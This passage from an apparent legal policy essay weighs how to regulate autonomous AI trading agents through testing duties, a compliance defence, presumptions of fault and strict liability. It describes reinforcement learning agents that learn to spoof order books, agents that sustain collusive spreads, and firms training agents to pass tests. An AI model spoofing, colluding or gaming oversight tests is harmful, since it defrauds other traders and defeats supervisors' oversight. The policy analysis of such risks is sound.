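FMSB concedes part of this in its case study of bond market making, in which two large dealers independently use reinforcement learning agents that adjust spreads, order sizes and quotes with little human input. An agent trained to get the best execution might learn that placing large orders on the opposite side of the book and quickly cancelling them affects its chance of a fill. FMSB accepts that, without constraints, this could emerge as an "unintended strategy". It adds that this autonomy would make it hard to decide how to test the system and whether its controls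 were "reasonably designed" under existing rules.

The review considers the risk of collusion between two agents no different in principle from that between two human traders or two highly automated firms. That is a fair description of the law, but Dou, Goldstein and Ji's agents also sustained high profits through a shared learning error, without any threat that a supervisor could look for. The review proposes independent monitoring for all these risks, and a named person responsible for each agent's code and another for its use.

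It rejects a separate regime for AI because it finds that wholesale firms don't currently run fully autonomous agents. The case study suggests that if they did, existing rules would need clearer testing standards. A legislator could add those standards to the trading rules for any system that chooses and cancels its own orders, without creating a separate regime.

### Objections to design duties

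Critics can argue that firms will comply with a design duty only on paper. In the Moscow Exchange's competition, one project in five had risk controls that did nothing, which supports this argument. The usual reply is to judge the agent's conduct in a test that the firm does not run itself. This makes empty compliance harder, though firms may still train agents to pass the test.

A detailed rule can also go out of date. FMSB warns that technology may quickly overtake any fixed boundary between AI and other methods, and notes that people already disagree about whether some machine learning counts as AI. A legislator can avoid much of this problem by basing the duty on what the software can do. A test such as whether the software can cancel its own orders will still make sense after firms have replaced reinforcement learning with other methods. The test will need regular changes, so the statute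 should leave its details to the supervisor.

The objection that a duty would protect dishonest firms is harder to answer. A firm could pass every test, later notice that its agent was spoofing, and still use its certificate as a defence against the supervisor. The law can reduce this danger by removing the certificate's protection once the firm knows of the misconduct or ignores an alert. But someone would have to prove what the firm knew, which brings back part of the difficulty of proving intent.

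A fixed testing cost would burden small firms most. A $200,000 test would take 0.2% of annual revenue from a firm that earns $100 million and 20% from one that earns $1 million. Exempting small firms would help them, but small traders can do serious harm. Sarao used ordinary off-the-shelf algorithms, and Yadav reports an allegation that his false orders made up about 29% of all sell orders in one futures market on the day of the flash crash. Subsidising tests for small firms would be safer than exempting them, as would letting them use an agent that a vendor has already had tested.

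Liability can discourage small firms too. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that when courts make mistakes, the risk of litigation keeps firms from entering a market or trying new ideas. Safety standards can encourage useful activity if firms that meet them face less liability.

### Combining duties with liability

**A compliance defence** protects a firm that took the required precautions. *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* (Poelzig and Dittrich, 2025) develops one for agents that trade on inside information (price-sensitive facts that are not yet public). European law presumes that a trader who had inside information used it, and a firm can hardly prove otherwise if nobody can trace its agent's reasoning. But the law already protects companies that set up effective barriers between their traders and inside information.

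Poelzig and Dittrich would extend this protection to AI systems. A firm would have to take technical precautions, such as blocking the agent's access to confidential files, that are reasonable given the state of the art, the risk and the cost. If the agent still traded on inside information, the firm would not have broken the law. If the precautions were inadequate, the law would treat the agent's trading as the firm's own.

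The defence would be harder to apply to spoofing. A firm can keep confidential files away from an agent, but most trading agents need to see the order book. A court would have to decide whether the firm's tests and order limits were good enough.

**A presumption of fault** applies when a firm has breached a duty. If the firm skipped the required test and its agent then spoofed, the firm would have to prove that it had not been careless or that the test would have made no difference. If this raised the chance of a successful case from 5% to 25%, the sanction needed to deter deliberate spoofing by firms without a valid test would fall from $12 million to $2.4 million. However, the presumption would not make the spoof easier to detect. It would also be safer to use in compensation claims than in cases seeking punishment, since Poelzig and Dittrich warn that the presumption of innocence may rule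 out even a finding of negligence when nobody could predict the agent's decision.

**Strict liability combined with a testing regime** makes the firm pay for harm even if it passed the official tests, so the firm has a reason to look for abuses those tests missed. The table shows the outcome under each combination if an agent gains $600,000 from spoofing and costs other traders $5 million, assuming someone detects the spoofing and proves the loss.

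| Combination | The firm met every duty | The firm skipped the test |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance defence | It keeps the $600,000, and the victims bear their losses | It is liable as if it had spoofed itself |
| Presumption of fault | The victims must prove carelessness and will probably fail | It pays unless it can rebut the presumption |
| Strict liability beside testing | It pays the $5 million but no penalty | It pays the $5 million and a penalty for the missing test |

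A full compliance defence is too generous, because a firm has no claim to profits from misleading other traders. The law could instead protect a compliant firm from penalties but still make it give up the $600,000. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that compliance should sometimes remove liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. In their theory, the case for protection depends on whether an activity is worth more to society than to the firm. Market making may qualify because it makes trading easier for everybody, but spoofing does not.

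Strict liability compensates victims best, but for a crash it would need a cap, compulsory insurance or a fund like Yadav's. Without any of these, a small firm that had passed every test could still go bankrupt and leave most of the loss unpaid.

None of these combinations would deal with two tested market makers whose spreads settle at four cents, because both firms have met their duties and committed no offence under American law. A legislature would first have to adopt a definition such as Hartline and colleagues' regret standard. It could then require each firm to give up the extra $1,000 a day without finding that either had been careless.
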